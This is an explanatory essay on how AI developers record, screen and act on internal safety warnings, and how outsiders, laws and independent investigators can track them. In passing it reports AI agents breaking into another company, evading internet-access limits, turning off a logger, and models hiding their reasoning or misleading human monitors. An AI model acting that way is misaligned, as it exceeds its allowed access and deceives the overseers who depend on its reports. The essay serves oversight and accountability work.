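The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained data on the internal reporting systems of more than 900 listed companies. The data covered nearly two million reports, according to Pelletier (2019) in *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Stubben and Welch saw only limited data about each report, without names or text. They measured how actively each company's staff used the system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with the company's later lawsuits.

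They published the research in a journal in 2020, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives their earlier figures. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one at the 84th percentile, went with these changes:

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
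|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch also found no sign that active use of internal reporting systems led to more reports to regulators. They attribute this to managers hearing about problems early enough to fix them. If more internal reports had just reflected more wrongdoing, lawsuits should have risen too.

This does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and in the part of the sample where Stubben and Welch could check, companies with weaker governance used their systems less. Good management could therefore explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. The reports also covered matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, which companies have handled for decades and which rarely ruin a company suddenly.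 An AI developer might avoid many small lawsuits and still face one enormous case in which an entry marked "risk accepted" is the main exhibit. The study is good evidence against a lawyer's claim that keeping records always increases liability, but it cannot show what would happen in such a case.

### Choosing among 500 warnings

A company cannot give every warning as much attention as entry 212 received. Suppose it receives 500 warnings a year, about two per working day, and 10 of them are serious. A screener reads them all and decides which to send for a full investigation. She catches 80 percent of the serious ones and wrongly sends 10 percent of the other 490.

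Her screen sends up 57 warnings, 8 serious and 49 not. An investigator who opens one of them has about a one-in-seven chance of finding something serious, compared with one in fifty in the original pile. But 2 serious warnings stay behind among the 443 that she did not send up. She could change this by being stricter or more lenient:

| Screen | Serious warnings sent up | Others sent up | Total sent up | Serious warnings missed |
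|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter: 50% of serious ones, 2% of the rest | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Original: 80% and 10% | 8 | 49 | 57 | 2 |
| Looser: 90% and 30% | 9 | 147 | 156 | 1 |

If a full investigation takes 20 hours, the tighter screen takes 300 hours a year, the original 1,140 and the looser one 3,120. Moving from the tighter screen to the original catches three more serious warnings, at 280 hours each. Moving from the original to the looser one catches one more and takes another 1,980 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That would still be worth a year's salary if the missed warning would have been about agents breaking into another company.

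But the company may not be able to buy those hours, because only a few people understand the models well enough to investigate. If they can handle 100 cases a year and take them in no particular order, they will reach about 6 of the 9 serious warnings that the looser screen passes on. The original screen would have given them 8. A looser screen can therefore make a company less safe unless the company also has more investigators.

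A second screener might help more. At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Suppose the second screener is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent. If they send up every warning that either considers serious, they would catch 96 percent of the serious ones and send up about 103 in total. That is more accurate than the looser screen and leaves fewer warnings to investigate. In practice, their mistakes won't be fully independent. Two security engineers may both dismiss a message about an agent's odd behavior for the same reason, so the second screener should come from a different specialty.

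NASA's selective screening can also prompt changes. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it sends each alert to an organization that can. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, an airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge the painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. An AI developer's screeners would have a harder job, because a researcher who thinks a model has become harder to monitor may need weeks to persuade anyone, while a pilot who misreads a sign can describe a hazard that the people in charge of it will understand at once.

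### What the number of warnings means

Executives will want to know whether the register is working. The number of warnings is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, found this out in a 1996 study of drug errors on eight hospital units. She surveyed the staff about their managers and teamwork, while trained investigators separately counted the errors they could detect. She expected better teams to make fewer errors.

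Instead, the units whose members rated their manager and team more highly had higher rates of detected errors. Her explanation, summarized in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, is that the rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse on one of the stricter units said the response to her mistake made her feel like a naughty toddler. Managers of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with their staff.

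With only eight units, Edmondson's comparison cannot rule out that more errors actually occurred under some of the well-liked managers. But it does show that nobody can read a low count as good news without knowing how people respond to mistakes. The differences appeared between units of the same hospital, so an AI developer should not assume that one company-wide survey describes every team. Comparing its teams will be harder than comparing hospital units, because nurses on different units give drugs in much the same way, while a team that trains models and one that tests them face different dangers.

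Setting a target for the number of warnings would do harm. *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, on the website of NAVEX, which supplied Stubben and Welch's data, reports that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, a goal that is easy to meet by not telling staff about the reporting system. The number of reports also depends on the level of activity. Reports to NASA fell by 39 percent in 2020, when airlines flew far less because of the pandemic.

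To estimate how many warnings go unreported, a company needs a check that doesn't depend on staff reports. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 drug errors for every one that staff had reported. A developer could have someone read a random sample of test transcripts and team chats, list the warnings in them, and count how many are in the register.

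Four other measures are better signs of whether the register works. Time to decision shows whether owners answer, but an average can hide the worst case. If nine owners decide within two days and the tenth still hasn't decided after 200, the median is still two days, so the keeper should also report the oldest undecided entry. An owner can shorten the time to decision by rejecting everything on the first morning, so the keeper should report it with the number of decisions that somebody later had to reverse.

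Repeated warnings about a problem the company has marked as resolved suggest that the fix failed or that nobody heard about it. The warnings are strongest as evidence when they come from people who have not spoken to each other, since six identical messages from one person, even if correct, reflect only one person's observations.

The share of closed entries that have evidence is useful only if someone checks the evidence. Each quarter, an outside reviewer could draw 20 closed entries at random and judge whether the evidence in each would convince a skeptical engineer. For entry 212, a note saying "retrained the agent" would fail, but the results of 2,000 new runs would probably pass.

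The fourth measure is a timed drill. A tester sends an invented warning through an ordinary route, such as a chat message on a Friday evening, and times how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the test. The tester reveals the drill before that person stops anything. Invented warnings can also measure how accurately screeners identify serious warnings. If screeners pass on 16 of 20 invented serious warnings, the best estimate is that they catch 80 percent, although the true figure could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. Invented warnings may be easier to recognize than real ones, because whoever wrote them knew what the danger was.

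### What three developers have published

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure, its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026). Staff can discuss a safety concern through normal channels or take it to Compliance, which tracks each concern. They can also report anonymously through a line that lets Compliance reply. The policy prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and allows staff to go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first.

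OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Its policy sets no such timelines for AI safety concerns. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts to decide whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, a decision based on sufficient information. If not, the team can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. It tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but the policy does not require anyone to record the reasons for the decision.

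This is partly reasonable, because compliance officers are not qualified to decide whether a model is safe. But the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had already reached people with the authority to decide. Compliance officers could have concluded that the right people had made the decision and ended their review there. The review would have helped only if they had gone on to ask whether the executives had enough information.

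OpenAI's plans since the Hugging Face intrusion are stricter about alerts. It wants its monitoring software to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the people it pages about the most severe alerts can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut down a test automatically if those people do not respond. This would be the kind of automatic escalation a register needs, but for alerts from software. The planned protocol also covers misaligned behavior that employees notice, though OpenAI has not said how quickly anyone must answer those employees.

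Google DeepMind relies largely on the rules of its parent company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected companies' survey answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). DeepMind's answers mentioned several internal policies and pointed to Google's public code of conduct, which tells employees and contractors where they can raise concerns and promises no retaliation. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still counted DeepMind as having no public policy of its own. Google described its investigation procedures and timeframes to the institute, but staff at other companies cannot compare them with their own.

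Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out how the company manages the risks of its most capable models, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in effect since July 8. Having three channels is fine if someone compares the reports they receive, but the list does not show whether anyone does. A contractor who noticed an agent turning off its logger might reasonably wonder which channel to use, because the incident is not yet a harmful use, calls for more than a suggestion, and may not be a breach.

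In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to check its own compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this promising but noted that Anthropic had not explained what it would measure or how the reviews would work.

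## Following an AI developer's warnings from outside

Nobody outside an AI developer can read its warning register, so regulators, reporters and the public must rely on what the company publishes and what its staff may lawfully tell them. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money for criticizing it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

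Kokotajlo shared the details with a reporter at the news site Vox, which published them that May. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. According to an online post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The others may have been released too, since few people would bother to announce it. Because of these agreements, former employees' silence before 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work.

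In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Six signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted permission to raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

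The signatories' last request was harder for a company to accept. They asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, which would leave each employee to judge when those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

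### What the law protects

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the European Union's protection for people who report breaches of its AI Act followed on August 2. The U.S. federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
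| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk," or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger |
| **To whom** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can investigate | The company, a public authority, and in some cases the public | Managers, federal agencies and Congress |

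SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. SB 53 would not protect the contractor from the earlier example who noticed an agent turning off its logger, because he is not an employee.

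Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Under such a rule, Citigroup would have had to update Richard Bowen in December 2007, when he was still waiting for a call about his e-mail.

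SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The intrusion at Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam complained that reporting such incidents was "still voluntary," which is roughly right for those below California's threshold.

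The public cannot request the individual reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. If the summaries include counts, outsiders will be able to track how many reports are filed each year without waiting for a disaster.

The EU's AI Act relies on the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which requires most employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and receive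 questions and answers. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but would probably struggle to enforce European job protection against an American employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. He tried in late September 2026 to have the Senate pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no rewards to whistleblowers. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

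Congress could also change California's rules. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The package it came from would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting.

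### Dangers that break no law

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand. No American law requires a company to build a model whose reasoning people can follow. An employee with this worry could use SB 53 only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the design created a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. A manager could fairly answer that the design does not lead to any particular disaster.

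European law leaves a smaller gap because it requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee can therefore argue that ignoring a danger is itself a breach. The American bill would go further by covering a company's failure to respond to a specific danger even where no other law applies, but a general fear that the company is moving too fast probably would not qualify.

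Legal protection for an employee who gives a warning depends as much on who receives it as on the danger it describes. An employee who sends the same document to California's attorney general and to a researcher at a nonprofit may be protected for the first disclosure but not the second. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The SEC's reward program applies only if the company has misled investors.

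In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three deny breaking any rules. In 2024, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

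Anthropic has since given its staff a clearer rule about what they can share with outsiders. Hindustan Times reports that it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. Unfortunately, the exception covers the subject that worried the three researchers at OpenAI.

### Keeping a log from outside

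A reporter, researcher or legislative aide can keep a log of public claims about an AI developer, similar to the company's register of internal warnings. Each claim gets its own entry, in the source's words. An article with four allegations gets four entries, because some may turn out to be true and others false.

The entry should give both the date the claim became public and the date the events supposedly happened. It should then describe the source's access, because a researcher who ran a test can describe its result, while a colleague who only heard about it can say no more than that people were talking about it. Finally, it should list any supporting documents and note whether the public can read them or only a reporter has seen them.

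The entry should also include the company's full reply and note any part of the claim the reply doesn't address. Someone should revisit the entry every few months to look for independent confirmation, which does not include other outlets repeating the same story.

Early accounts often contain small errors. For instance, news reports disagreed about who had received the fired researchers' open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists board members and three separate bodies, so the other reports probably each gave part of the list. The letter itself would show whether this is right.

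The log should keep claims that nobody ever confirms, as well as alarms that came to nothing. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of insiders raising concerns about AI and published 22. It found that all six cases with named insiders led to some change at the company. That result can't show how often speaking up works, because AIWI left out at least 48 cases and the named ones include some of the most famous in the industry.

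### How much each kind of source can prove

**Court papers** range from very good to nearly worthless as evidence. California's complaint against OpenAI is weak evidence for now because it is untested, but any staff messages the case makes public would be the best evidence available.

An AI developer's incident reports are usually dated and specific, but the developer chooses what goes into them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

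**System cards** are documents that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. They are good evidence of what the developer knew at launch, but they seldom record who objected. They also contain little about models that the company never releases, although some developers publish separate risk reports. In one such report in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2," according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

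**Press interviews** vary in reliability, depending on what the source could see and whether the reporter checked the account against documents. Warnings from inside AI companies now commonly become public this way. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them about OpenAI.

**Resignations** are easy to date, and someone who gives up a well-paid job is probably sincere, but they may be mistaken or may not say what went wrong. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and had excellent access, wrote when he left in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to act on one's values. He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. His letter therefore gave outsiders almost nothing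 to check.

### David Robinson and the Axios report

David Robinson spent about three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for managing dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches. He left in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* that October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken." Financial Express quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

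On November 24, the news site Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to control. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) describes the report as based on more than 20 interviews, while Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* refers to more than two dozen sources. Both descriptions can be true, but a log should use Axios's own wording.

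Here is one claim from each:

| Field | Robinson | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear will lead to serious failures | Some internal models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors |
| **Made public** | October 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| **Date of events** | His years at OpenAI, with incidents from July and September 2026 as examples | Not reported |
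| **Source's access** | Led work on safety transparency | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
| **Documents** | OpenAI's published accounts of the incidents | None reported |
| **Company's reply** | OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down | OpenAI has new safety requirements that could slow releases; Anthropic may hold back "even when it costs us" |
| **Later confirmation** | None for the general claim | None for this claim |
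| **What would help settle it** | Launch decisions that show staff asking for more time, and the answers | The model's name, the test and the transcripts |

Robinson's two examples from OpenAI were the Hugging Face intrusion and a training run in which a model got around limits on its internet access. In the second incident, the monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI had already reported both incidents, so the essay adds his judgment of them but no new facts. His judgment deserves some weight because he had read and edited so much of the company's safety work, but it would deserve more if he had named a launch that OpenAI rushed and the person who objected.

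Robinson addressed his essay to the public after he left, so it is also not an internal warning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. This resembles Albert Hirschman's account of people who leave when speaking up seems useless. It would help to know what Robinson told his managers before he left and how they replied.

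The Axios report's claim about deceptive explanations is fairly specific and would be alarming if true, but outsiders cannot tell which model gave them, when, or in how many tests. Anthropic's August disclosure confirms that the company was using a powerful unreleased model, but not that the model deceived anyone.

The more than 20 interviews Axios conducted are good evidence that the worry is common among the people it reached. They are weaker evidence of how a model behaves, since many of those people may have heard about the same few tests. Some interviewees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. A headline such as International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* makes them sound more united than they were.

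### Why a dated document is worth more

A general alarm is weak evidence of a particular fault because people would often raise it even if that fault did not exist. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company ran a certain test in June without proper monitoring. Suppose also that the chance of an employee publicly complaining about the company's carelessness is 60 percent if the test was not properly monitored and 40 percent if it was, because employees have many other reasons to complain. Hearing the complaint should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 14 percent.

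Suppose a reporter then publishes an e-mail from June 12 in which an engineer tells her manager that nobody is monitoring the test. Perhaps such an e-mail would exist and come out in 30 percent of cases where the fault was real. Because the engineer could be mistaken, it might also come out in 1 percent of cases where there was no fault. With those figures, the estimate rises to about 77 percent.

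The percentages are invented, but a document like this also gives other people something to check. They can ask the manager whether he read it, look for his answer and compare it with the test's records. People could check Bowen's e-mail to Citigroup's executives this way because it had a date, four recipients and figures. Nobody can do the same with a statement that a company's culture is broken.

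If no such e-mail appears, the outsider should lower the estimate only slightly, from 10 percent to about 7 percent, because most warnings never leave the company. A general alarm can also matter by itself. If many safety staff distrust their managers, legislators have good reason to ask for documents, even though they can't infer from the distrust what the documents contain.

### Six days at OpenAI

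Outside investigators can see documents that never reach the press. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let Greenblatt and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work in its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The investigators had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to analyze the data.

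METR had recently described what a full investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The six days fell well short of that:

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model; OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
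| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behavior. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

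The June 27 alert fell within the investigation's dates, but none of the seven questions covered what staff had known, whether anyone had objected, or who had decided to let the test continue. The investigators' report therefore can't confirm or contradict the account of the two employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of the gap. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they had marked. These marks show readers where information is missing, including information about how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

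Critics mainly object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the limits. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI dictated the terms, restricted the scope to about a week and allowed only a few days on site. The objection is fair, because a company that chooses the period and the questions can leave out the weeks in which its own staff look worst. The limits are a weaker reason to distrust what the investigators did report, because the investigators published those limits.

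They also had to leave much of the transcript reading to AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the incident. They acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and could have misled them on purpose. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents it was reviewing. With more time, people could have read more of the transcripts, though no small team could have read them all.

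Wijk and colleagues argue that it is still very valuable to bring in independent researchers early. OpenAI was still investigating, so its understanding changed along with theirs, and they could ask for more data as new questions came up. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search. They traced a random sample of the agents' messages back to these transcripts to check that little was missing. A team that arrived months later, after the company had settled on its own account of events, might have found it harder to get the larger set.

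Early access makes most sense as the first stage of a longer investigation. A small team can establish basic facts within weeks, and a second team can later examine training, safeguards and staff decisions. For the Hugging Face incident, nobody has announced a second stage that would cover what OpenAI's staff knew.

### What embedded assessors may publish

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the agreements fall short of that pledge, because OpenAI can often approve the assessment teams' members and choose which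 staff they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi also thinks OpenAI has not kept the pledge, but he welcomes its choice of assessors and is glad the assessments are happening at all.

Apollo's terms are the most useful for judging whether an internal warning could become public this way. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

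Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she warned her manager in May about a test. Apollo can publish this only if it finds her e-mail or OpenAI confirms her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is better than silence because readers would know that something was missing, but they wouldn't learn what she had said. However, the rule protects OpenAI and its staff from accusations that rest on one person's memory.

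Who gets interviewed could matter more than the rule on publication. If OpenAI doesn't put the engineer on the interview list, Apollo may never hear of her warning. OpenAI could largely fix this by letting any employee contact the assessors in confidence and letting the assessors search its record of safety concerns themselves.
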